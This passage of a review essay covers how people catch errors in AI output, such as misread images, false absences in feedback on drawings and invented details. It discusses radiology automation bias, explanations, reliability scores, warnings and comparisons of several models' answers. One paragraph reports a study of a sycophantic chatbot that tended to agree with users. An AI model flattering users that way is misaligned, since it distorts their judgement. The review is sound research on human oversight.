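These experiments can be criticized for making errors unusually common or using a fictitious AI. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms, far more than Sánchez says radiologists meet in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in that study or in Bernstein and colleagues' study. The radiologists in the latter also often took part on days without clinical work, so they were probably less tired than usual.

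The differences between these experiments and ordinary work could affect the results in either direction. Radiologists may check more carefully when a mistake could harm a real patient. But people who see many errors have more reason to become suspicious, so rarer errors could be more persuasive. Tired readers with a long queue may also check less than volunteers who know they are being studied. The experiments show that skilled people can follow wrong suggestions about images they can see, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

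The high error rates are also less of a problem for feedback on drawings. In Bewersdorff and colleagues' study, 41% of feedback items contained at least one grounding error, so a teacher using such a model could see errors at least as often as Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did.

Some kinds of error are also more common than others. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, a typical detection system will produce about eight false findings for every true one. A radiologist using such a system would see false marks constantly but would rarely see an aneurysm that the software had missed. The radiologist could therefore learn to doubt the software's findings but trust it completely when it reports nothing.

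The Swedish MASAI trial of real software, which Sánchez also reviews, shows that automation bias doesn't have to cancel the benefits of AI. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and their screen-reading workload was 44% lower. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was the same in both groups.

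These results cover the whole screening process, so they don't show how often the radiologists rejected the software's errors. A process can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists follow some wrong suggestions. Similarly, AI feedback could help a school's pupils on average while still asking some of them for arrows they have already drawn.

### From marks to written reports

A reader can check a mark quickly by inspecting the marked area. Sánchez suggests that a written diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial with 50 doctors and written cases, access to GPT-4 hardly changed their scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have been unable to tell when its advice was better than their own, but the trial did not test this explanation.

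Feedback on a drawing falls between the two. "Your red arrows stand out well" is nearly as easy to check as a mark, once the teacher looks at the arrows. But a paragraph of feedback makes many such claims without showing where to look, so the teacher has to find every object again.

The closest medical equivalent is a radiologist editing a report that a model drafted from an image. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports, published up to May 2026, and judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias. In one study of chest X-rays, experts accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and the AI reports missed findings slightly more often (18.5% against 17.8%). In a second study, which tested collaboration between clinicians and AI,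 the AI reports were equivalent or preferred in 78% of cases from one dataset and 56% from the other, but clinically significant errors remained.

These figures are better evidence of the quality of the reports than of the skill of the people who check them. Huang and colleagues recorded error rates, acceptance, reporting time and the amount of editing. Measuring detection would also require knowing which statements in each draft were false and how many of those the radiologist removed before signing it.

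The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. In one study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but when the AI drafted the report's conclusions, radiologists spent more time editing and changed more of the text. They may have been correcting errors or only rewriting sentences they didn't like. A draft that a radiologist hardly changes is just as ambiguous, because the draft may have been accurate or the radiologist may have missed its errors.

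## Whether explanations, reliability scores and warnings help

A teacher reading a paragraph of feedback gets little help in deciding which sentence to doubt. Developers could have the model give its reasons, show a score for how reliable each answer seems, or warn users that the model makes mistakes. Any of these might help people tell false claims from true ones, or it might just make them suspicious of everything.

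### The case for explanations

An explanation gives the reader something to check. When feedback wrongly implies that something is missing from a drawing by advising the reader to add it, an explanation can make the claim about the drawing explicit, as in "Add arrows to show water rising from the sea, because the only arrows in your drawing show rain."

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister et al. (2021) put error detection first among the purposes of explanations, ahead of helping people reach more accurate answers and decide how far to trust the model. He et al. cite earlier research suggesting that explanations can help people detect errors in answers to factual questions.

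A written explanation is more text from the same model, so it can contain grounding errors of its own. It may also leave out what influenced the answer. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered questions about simple shapes. The researchers added a misleading hint to the text and misleading marks to the image. In 49 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint and marks pointed to. Its explanation mentioned only the text hint in 35 of those cases and acknowledged the marks in only eight.

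An incomplete explanation can still help someone who has the image, because they can check its claims against the image whether or not the model used them to produce its answer. Someone without the image can't do this, and may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the output is closely based on the image.

### Heat maps and matching patches

Early research explained image models mostly with pictures rather than sentences. Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four methods on software that labels photographs. GradCAM and BagNet colour the parts of the photograph that counted most towards the label. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to small, similar patches from training photographs, such as one wing to another.

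The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. Many of the photographs showed birds, which few participants could identify, and others showed everyday objects. The researchers usually hid the labels, so participants had to judge from the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The last column below gives discrimination, calculated from the reported averages.

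| Method | Photographs | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.1 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.5 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.5 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.1 |
| GradCAM | Everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.4 |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.0 |

The explanations did little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, and with every method participants believed more than half of the wrong ones. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore don't show that the explanations made people more trusting.

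In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought correct. With GradCAM's explanations of bird photographs, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the software had identified the bird correctly, but only 26% of the time when it had not, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. To switch to a model without them, they wanted its accuracy to be 6.2% higher for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for a school project, and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. A survey asking users whether they liked explanations would probably have produced a favourable result.

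### Explanations from a system that could not see colour

Written explanations should be easier to check than heat maps. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations would reveal a simple fault. They gave three small question-answering systems either colour images or greyscale versions. The 160 participants always saw the images in colour and didn't know that the systems sometimes received them in greyscale. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations.

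The researchers chose questions that a system answered correctly when the image was in colour but wrongly when it was in greyscale, so they could attribute the mistakes to the missing colour. Participants then rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5. If the explanations exposed the fault, participants who saw them should have rated the system's colour recognition lower than those who did not.

| Average ratings when the system saw greyscale | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
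|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 to 1.8 | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

The ranges cover different systems and sets of images. Explanations raised the ratings of every ability, including the one the system lacked.

The reason may be that the explanations mentioned colours as though the system had seen them. One system working in greyscale was asked what season a photograph showed and answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The correct answer was summer, but the trees were green, as a system could guess from what trees usually look like. A participant who compared the explanation with the photograph would have found that the colour was correct and might reasonably have concluded that the system could see colour.

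Participants still rated the systems far lower when the systems had seen the images in greyscale, presumably because they could see that the answers were wrong. But when the system had seen colour, most already gave it the top rating for colour, which left little room for explanations to raise it further. Explanations therefore probably narrowed the gap between the ratings of a working system and a faulty one, meaning participants distinguished less well between the two. These ratings measure how participants judged the system's abilities, not how many errors they caught. They matter mainly because someone who thinks a system sees colours well has less reason to check the next colour it mentions.

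### Accurate explanations of wrong answers

Doctors reading an X-ray have more reason to check an explanation than online workers rating a system. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by AI, such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. A quarter of them came with no explanation, and the rest were split evenly between a heat map, a written explanation, and both.

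Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four displays.

Three radiologists had also rated how accurate each explanation was. Inaccurate explanations helped participants reject wrong suggestions, but also led them to doubt correct ones. Participants were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when its explanation was accurate. In one case, the software wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation persuaded participants to agree.

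This suggests that participants did judge the explanations on their content. But an explanation can be accurate while the answer is wrong. A model might write, "Your drawing shows the sea, a cloud and rain, so add arrows to show water rising from the sea." The teacher can confirm the sea, the cloud and the rain, and may then accept the request for arrows without checking whether the drawing already has them.

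### Scoring an explanation

Two scores from He and colleagues are meant to help with both problems: Visual Fidelity, for matching the image, and Contrastiveness, for ruling out other answers.

To calculate Visual Fidelity, a model first turns the visual details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions. A verifier then answers each question by looking at the image. The score is the share of answers that are "yes":

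Visual Fidelity = details confirmed ÷ details checked

To calculate Contrastiveness, a model first hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that the word "noon" can't give the answer away. Another model then estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the remaining text supports each possible answer:

Contrastiveness = support for the given answer ÷ total support for all possible answers

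In the example of the photograph with the clock, the model answered "noon" when the right answer was "afternoon". The verifier confirmed half of the details in its explanation, so Visual Fidelity was 0.50. The support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, with practically none for dawn:

Contrastiveness = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57

"Afternoon" scored well because the explanation mentioned a clock and daylight but not the time, so most of it would fit an afternoon too. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to make a reader hesitate.

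Both scores are needed because Contrastiveness doesn't use the image. If the model had invented a clock face showing twelve, Contrastiveness would have risen, and only Visual Fidelity could have shown that the detail was false. An explanation consisting of true but irrelevant details would have perfect Visual Fidelity but, ideally, low Contrastiveness.

Visual Fidelity does not check claims that something is missing from a drawing, because the model that writes its yes-or-no questions is instructed to skip anything the explanation describes as absent. If an explanation wrongly said that no arrows rise from the sea, the verifier would receive no question about the arrows, and the score would depend only on the other details, which could all be correct. False absences were by far the most common error in Bewersdorff and colleagues' study, so the score would need different questions to protect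 pupils from them.

He and colleagues tested whether the scores were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, using three models and 500 questions from each of three collections. On A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, the combined score averaged about 0.3 higher for right answers. The scores worked less well on VizWiz, which has photographs and questions from blind people. For GPT-4o's answers there, the combined score averaged 0.08 lower for right answers than for wrong ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

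Part of the reason was that VizWiz's reference answers are strict. GPT-4o correctly identified a photograph as downtown Toronto, but this was marked wrong because the reference answers were phrases such as "tall buildings". An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong but had Visual Fidelity scores above 0.9, and found that 12 were valid and eight were wrong. The expert checked only high-scoring answers, so the review can't show how well the scores would have done with better reference answers. That uncertainty matters because VizWiz is the collection closest to what blind users ask.

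### What the scores did for readers

He and colleagues then tested the scores on people who could not see the image. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and judged the answer correct or incorrect or said they were unsure. In the main comparison, each group of 30 people made 300 judgements on 100 A-OKVQA questions. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. They earned ten cents for each right judgement and lost ten for each wrong one.

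Participants who saw only the explanation judged 59.1% of the answers correctly. Those who also saw the combined score, presented as the AI's confidence in its explanation, judged 70.2% correctly. They believed fewer wrong answers (45.3% instead of 60.7%) and rejected fewer right ones (8.7% instead of 14.0%). The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" responses, but these made up about 9% of responses in both groups, so they don't explain the gain.

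Another group saw a random number presented in the same way, which makes it possible to distinguish users getting better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones from users simply doubting all outputs more. The table counts "incorrect" responses as flags and leaves out "unsure" responses. Its figures are calculated from the paper's results.

| Shown with the explanation | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Criterion (c) |
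|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 15% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Random number | 40% | 21% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Visual Fidelity, as a number | 37% | 11% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Visual Fidelity, in words | 49% | 12% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Contrastiveness, as a number | 36% | 9% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Contrastiveness, in words | 40% | 17% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Combined score | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The random number made people more doubtful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It cut belief in wrong answers by 10 points, about two-thirds as much as the combined score did, so measuring only over-reliance could have made a random number look like a useful safety feature.

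The combined score improved discrimination from 0.6 to 1.3. This is good evidence that a reliability score can help people who have only the text, although they still missed half of the wrong answers. Many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, because each group had only 30 people.

He and colleagues also replaced the numbers with descriptions. For Visual Fidelity, participants saw up to two details that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it had not. For Contrastiveness, they saw other answers the explanation also supported, which for the photograph with the clock would have included "afternoon". According to the paper's introduction, descriptions improved accuracy further, but the detailed results are mixed. Describing Visual Fidelity raised accuracy from 62.9% to 68.6%, and from 64.7% to 69.1% on VizWiz. Describing Contrastiveness lowered accuracy from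 64.1% to 61.3%. None of the descriptions beat the combined score on A-OKVQA.

A description of what failed a check could be more useful to a teacher than a number, because it shows which part of the drawing to look at. The study couldn't test this because its participants had no image.

Participants seem to have trusted high scores and distrusted low ones, whatever the label said. When the researchers changed only the label, for example by presenting the combined score as a measure of how accurately the explanation described the image, participants' accuracy changed by less than three points for the combined score and for Visual Fidelity. It rose by five points when the researchers presented Contrastiveness as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct, but chance could explain the difference. If people do respond to scores this way, a badly designed score with a reassuring name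 could do harm.

### What explanations did on their own

A further experiment by the same researchers showed participants the answer first, then the explanation, and finally a score. It therefore provides the comparison without explanations that Kim, Meister and colleagues' study lacked. Pooling the seven groups that answered A-OKVQA questions gives these results:

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
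|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 71% | 24% |
| Accuracy of the other judgements | 59% | 61% |

The explanations led most of the unsure participants to make up their minds, but their judgements were barely better than before. Deciding is a reasonable gamble for someone playing for ten cents, since 61% is better than even. The woman with the medicine bottle would be safer staying unsure, because she would then have a reason to call the pharmacist.

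These results apply most directly to people who have only the text. But the study did not specifically recruit blind people. Its participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and they judged photographs of other people's surroundings. A blind user at home can often touch the object or remember buying it, so a low score might prompt them to use evidence that these participants didn't have. The answers also came from LLaVA, a small model from 2023. A newer model may make fewer mistakes but explain them more convincingly.

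The study also didn't test a simpler display, the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On the A-OKVQA questions, LLaVA's probability differed from its actual accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the combined score. The combined score separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, but the probability might have helped readers almost as much. On a harder set of questions covering many academic subjects, the probability was off by 36 points and the combined score by 14. A score based on the explanation therefore seems most worthwhile for difficult questions, but the study didn't test the harder set with people.

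### General warnings

A general warning is easy to add, and many chatbots already display one. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a warning on 419 people who read answers to general questions, without images. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of them true, six with subtle falsehoods and six with blatant ones. About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

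| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of subtle falsehoods | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of blatant falsehoods | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtle falsehoods detected | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant falsehoods detected | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful of false answers but not of true ones, so it seems to have slightly improved their ability to tell them apart. This is surprising because the same warning appeared on every answer, whether true or false. It may have prompted people to read more carefully and make better use of what they already knew.

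Careful readers had a chance of noticing the falsehoods, which the researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to invent. One blatant example claimed that the sun looks neon green from space and that its colour is a closely guarded secret. General knowledge is much less useful for detecting grounding errors, because nobody can use it to work out whether a particular pupil drew arrows. A warning might still help a teacher by prompting a second look at the drawing, but it could only increase doubt for someone with no other evidence.

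The warning also didn't stop people from liking or sharing false answers, even though they rated those answers as less accurate. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, so the warning was more justified than it would be in most apps.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment that included images, had less encouraging results. It compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice: putting a standard disclaimer on every piece of advice, highlighting words that the model had generated with low probability, and having the advice imply an answer without stating it. The 400 participants worked on logic problems or estimated a number from an image.

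*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a later review, reports that each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people even became more confident after making a poor decision about the advice. Like the random number in He and colleagues' study, these methods seem to have done more to make people doubt advice than to help them tell good advice from bad.

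The two experiments' results may differ because participants had different goals. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge accuracy, so the warning supported the task they already had. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people were solving a problem and had to decide along the way whether to use the advice. A teacher trying to return a stack of drawings by Friday is closer to the second situation. The disclaimer's creators also acknowledge that any effect may fade with long-term use, as users get used to the sentence.

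A warning can also lower people's opinion of a system without making them much more resistant to its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect on their opinion of it. Banners that explicitly warned of its tendency to agree made people see it as less objective, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. The conversations involved no images, and flattery is a different problem from a false description, but the result is a reason to measure what people do after a warning as well as what they say about the system.

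Warnings that appear on only some items can also make people trust the unmarked items too much. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that marked images as AI-generated, in a survey of 1,354 people. The labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, but they also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images. If software marked only the doubtful comments in a pupil's feedback, a teacher might likewise stop checking the unmarked ones, including any false comments that the software had missed.

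## Whether comparing answers or marking the image helps

A teacher who sees a general warning knows that some of the comments may be wrong, but not which ones. Software can be more specific by showing several answers to the same question, so the teacher sees where they differ, or by marking the part of the drawing that a comment is about.

### Why answers differ when the evidence is weak

A model builds an answer by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from several candidates, partly at random. It almost always chooses a candidate that the image makes far more likely than the rest, but if the image leaves several about equally likely, the choice varies. Asking the same question again can then produce a different answer.

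A model may misread the blurred medicine label, which says 2.5 ml, as "5 ml". The table shows how likely a user is to get at least one answer other than "5 ml" by repeating the question, assuming the answers are independent.

| Chance of "5 ml" in each answer | At least one of three answers differs | At least one of nine answers differs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 99% |
| 90% | 27% | 61% |
| 99% | 3% | 9% |

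If a model wrongly gives a dose as 5 ml in 60% of its answers, asking it three times will probably reveal a contradiction. If it makes the mistake 99% of the time, it will probably give the same wrong answer nine times in a row. Repeated answers show how consistent the model is, but the language prior can make it consistently wrong. Five millilitres is a standard spoonful, so the model may give that dose whenever the print is hard to read.

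A second model may make different errors. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named different tissues for a microscope slide that Asadi and colleagues never supplied. But different companies train their models on much of the same kind of material, so three models may all suggest adding arrows that the pupil has already drawn, and the teacher may mistake this shared error for confirmation.

People seem to notice contradictions they come across. In a text-only experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. They relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. *SPICA* (2024) describes a system that lets blind and low-vision people explore the frames and objects in a video. Some participants spotted errors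 because a description clashed with the narration. One rejected the software's name for an object because the scene was a kitchen, and guessed that it was a cutting board or a washcloth. Others couldn't work out what was wrong and usually skipped that part of the description.

### An experiment with nine descriptions

Chen, Iyer and Pavel tested their comparison tool with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI image descriptions. They chose nine images on which models were likely to disagree. Three involved tasks that are hard for models, such as reading a map of Europe covered in numbers. Three were poor photographs, including one of medicine, and three involved taste, such as whether a shirt matched trousers.

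GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times. Participants received a single description, a list of all nine, or a merged version that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from all nine. The merged version joined conflicting details with "or" and came with a summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one mentioned. Every participant used each format for three images, one of each kind. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion.

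The researchers then looked at the images to see which flags were right. The counts below cover 45 readings in each format.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
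| Sound claims flagged (false positives) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Participants flagged far more when they had several descriptions, and their flags were at least as accurate. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 78% of flags were correct with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version. The hypothetical reviewer B also flagged more than reviewer A, but B's flags were much less accurate.

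Participants' reasons for doubt also depended on how many descriptions they saw. With one description, 13 of the 24 flags were for a lack of detail, five were for tentative wording, and four came from experience of models' usual mistakes, such as misread numbers. The wording misled at least one participant, who thought the description of a graph was very reliable because it never used the word "perhaps". That graph was among the images that led to the most factual errors in the study. With several descriptions, participants relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between them, which prompted 97 of the 101 flags on the list and 112 of the 118 on the merged version.

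Inconsistency between descriptions is a better clue to an error than tone, but participants sometimes mistook an omission for a disagreement. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on the map because only some of the models' descriptions included the country. The map contained so many numbers that each description covered only a few of them.

The ratings suggest that a single description can be persuasive. Before the experiment, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated the single descriptions at 5.78, although the researchers had chosen the images for their difficulty. The two questions may not be strictly comparable, but participants seem to have trusted the descriptions they were shown more than AI descriptions in general.

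### What the "4.9x" figure measures

Chen, Iyer and Pavel report that the merged version increased people's ability to identify unreliable claims by 4.9 times. This figure is the ratio of all flags, including mistaken ones (118 to 24). They don't report how many false claims each format contained, so hit rates can't be calculated.

Participants caught 63 incorrect claims with the merged version and seven with a single description, but the merged version drew on nine descriptions, so it must have contained more errors to find. If it contained nine times as many different errors, participants caught the same share of errors in both formats. Some errors probably appeared in several descriptions, which would make the increase less than ninefold. The share caught therefore probably rose, by an unknown amount.

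Merging also makes false claims more common relative to true ones. Suppose nine descriptions each make ten claims about the same ten details, and each gets one detail wrong in its own way. If the merged version states each of the ten true claims once and keeps all nine false ones, about 47% of its claims are false, compared with 10% in each original description. A reader who flagged claims at random would be right nearly five times as often, so some of the improvement from 78% to 88% may have come from the higher share of false claims rather than from readers getting better at spotting them.

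The fairer comparison is between the list and the merged version, because both came from the same nine descriptions. Participants caught more incorrect claims with the merged version (63 against 42) and raised fewer false alarms (13 against 17). This suggests that having software line up the differences helps, and 13 of the 15 participants complained that the list gave them too much to process. But the paper does not report a significant difference in the number of flags between these two formats, only between each of them and the single description.

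The researchers also told participants to look for unreliable claims, which encouraged suspicion. Every image was difficult or ambiguous, so the lower reliability ratings may have been justified. With some easy images, the study could have tested whether people still trusted accurate descriptions that differed only in emphasis.

A stricter experiment would plant known errors in one description, then show some people only that description and others the same description with several more of the same image. That would give hit rates and false alarm rates for the same material. The experiment would also need current models. The three in this study are old, and newer ones may disagree less often, either because they make fewer mistakes or because they increasingly make the same ones.

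### Choosing what to compare and how to show it

Software can get different answers by repeating a question, rewording it or putting it to another model. A small change of wording can change the answer. When Chen, Iyer and Pavel asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, the answer was that they didn't really match, but when they asked whether the clothes went well together, the answer described them as "a fairly standard casual combination". A participant who heard only one of these answers would not have known how easily it could change.

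The researchers also list a fourth option, using several images, which their prototype doesn't offer. It deserves more attention because it is the only one of the four that can supply evidence missing from the first photograph. For example, if a label is blurred in that photograph, three models reading it all rely on the same blurred image.

The best unit of comparison depends on the task. Someone memorising a poem needs to know about every word that differs, while someone choosing a caption for a holiday photograph may prefer to read whole descriptions. The prototype breaks descriptions into separate facts, so it can treat "a red shirt" and "a crimson top" as agreement.

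It can then show how many answers support each fact, but these figures are easy to misread. In one of the paper's examples, a coffee table has a marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%) top, and the shelf behind it holds a television (33%). The 33% for glass means that the other answers gave a different material, while the 33% for the television means that the others didn't mention one. A listener who treats both numbers as a measure of doubt will distrust the television for the same poor reason that the participant distrusted Romania.

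Participants disagreed about which indicator was best. Five preferred to hear which models supported a detail, four preferred percentages, two preferred phrases such as "well supported", and four wanted no indicator because the description sounded more natural without one. They agreed more about the general approach, with 14 preferring some form of comparison to a single description and 11 ranking the summary of agreements and disagreements first. One participant valued the comparison because it revealed that only one model had mentioned that the subject of a photograph was out of focus.

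Of the 18 images that participants brought themselves, 14 involved what the researchers considered high stakes, such as a medicine dose or the path of a tornado. These are sensible uses for a tool that takes longer to listen to. But a patient who hears that the dose is "2.5 ml or 5 ml" still doesn't know which to take. Comparing answers can stop someone from acting on a wrong one, but they still have to find the right one elsewhere.

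### How a mark on the image narrows the check

A box, arrow or highlighted region helps people who can see the image by showing them where to look. Suppose the feedback on the water-cycle drawing praises the pupil's "red arrows" and a box surrounds the arrows in question. The teacher can see at once that they are blue. A badly placed mark can be just as informative. If the feedback praises a river but the box surrounds a bare hillside, the teacher has good reason to think there is no river.

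But a model can't mark what it has overlooked. If it missed the sun in the corner of the drawing, the feedback will have no comment or box for the sun, and a teacher who moves from box to box may never look there. In some of the earlier studies, when the software missed a cancer, radiologists using it were more likely to miss that cancer than when they read without the software.

False absences are harder to mark, because an object reported as missing has no location. Software could instead highlight where the object should appear. If a request for arrows came with a highlight on the space between the sea and the cloud, the teacher would see the three arrows already there. This might be the most useful kind of mark for drawings, given how common false absences are, but nobody seems to have tested it.

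The model also has to put the mark in the right place. *GAVEL* (2026) tests whether models can explain an error in a caption and draw a box around the visual evidence, which is difficult for current models. GPT-5 mini tended to draw larger boxes, which leave the reader with more to search, but training a model on human annotations improved where it placed them. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites research that found no causal link between training models to locate objects and fewer invented objects in their output.

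### Annotated feedback on student designs

The closest experiment to marked-up feedback on a drawing comes from graphic design. In *VizCrit*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that draws feedback on top of a student's design. They watched nine experienced designers annotate beginners' work, then wrote algorithms that imitate those annotations for four principles, such as alignment and the use of white space.

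In the experiment, 36 novices each revised a flawed design with one of three kinds of feedback. One group read general, textbook-style advice. Another saw marks on the design that drew attention to a principle, and the third saw marks that identified a specific problem and suggested a fix. The third group's designs ended up with fewer problems than the textbook group's. Its members also rated their own creativity higher, but independent experts saw no significant difference in creativity, and no group learned significantly more than another.

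These results don't isolate the effect of the marks. The third group also received specific diagnoses and solutions, which might have worked just as well in plain text. To show that marks help, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same diagnoses and solutions without the marks.

Li, Cao and colleagues did not report whether novices noticed faulty feedback. The marks came from purpose-built algorithms, not from a multimodal model that might misread the design. They suspect that some novices overestimated their own creativity because they trusted the tool's suggestions and felt they were making progress. A pupil who follows precise but mistaken marks on a drawing could feel the same progress while adding arrows that were never missing.

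### What happens when people can see the source passage

A more direct test used written documents, where showing the relevant passage is comparable to marking a region of an image. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had made the wrong answers plausible, for instance by replacing camera traps with drones that carried thermal cameras, and had matched their style to the correct ones.

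One group of participants had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the whole article, and faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but were less likely to detect errors.

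The test put the explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Even then, its explanations sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer. The contrast is still useful for designing feedback on images. The paragraphs came from the original, so readers could judge them for themselves, whereas an explanation added more text for them to trust. The equivalent for a drawing would be a crop of it beside each comment.

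Crops may help less than the paragraphs did, for two reasons. First, a simple word search chose the paragraphs, but software that crops a drawing has to interpret it, and may misread it in the same way as the model that wrote the feedback. Second, a crop, like a text excerpt, can leave out something important. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who read excerpts worked faster but missed more of the key information, and their own results suggest that the full source may be better for complex answers. A user could check "Add labels to the sea and the cloud" against a small crop, but would need the whole page to check "Your drawing doesn't show a complete cycle."

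Putting the evidence beside the claim may also make people more likely to look at it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking written claims, people engaged with sources substantially more when the evidence appeared alongside the AI's output than when they had to follow a link. A teacher might check pupils' drawings less often if each one is in a separate file than if it appears next to the feedback. There seems to be no experiment comparing how many planted false comments about an image people catch with and without links to the relevant regions, so this is an inference from text.

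### Exploring an image by touch

A phone can turn visual marks into sound for people who can't see them. *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls* (France, 2023) describes ImageExplorer, an iPhone app that gives a caption for a picture and then reads out the name of each object as the user's finger moves over it. The user can also ask for a second layer of detail, such as the clothes a person is wearing.

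Touching the picture can expose errors in a caption that sounds complete. If the caption describes a man riding a horse but the user finds only a man and a bench by touch, the user has a reason to doubt it. The app runs several recognition systems, so touching the picture also lets the user compare one system's output with another's. France notes that these outputs sometimes conflict. Such conflicts are a fault in a product meant to describe images, but they can warn the user of an error.

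Anhong Guo, who led the project, told France that results from 2022 show the app helps people make "more informed judgements" about captions. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues write that the same research showed blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors. As with reviewer B, being more sceptical doesn't by itself mean that they detected errors better.

The user is also touching the software's map of the picture, which includes only what the software has found. If the software missed a dog, the user hears nothing when touching the spot where the dog should be. The University of Michigan says its progress cues ensure that users miss no elements, but the cues can cover only the elements on the map.

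Exploring an image by touch may take longer and be more mentally demanding than reading a caption, according to *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024). People won't catch many errors with a check they rarely use, and in the app's first 12 months of public use, 371 people uploaded 651 images, an average of fewer than two each. They may have stopped for many reasons other than the effort, and a log of what they tapped can't show whether they caught any errors.

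### A mark on a redrawn photograph

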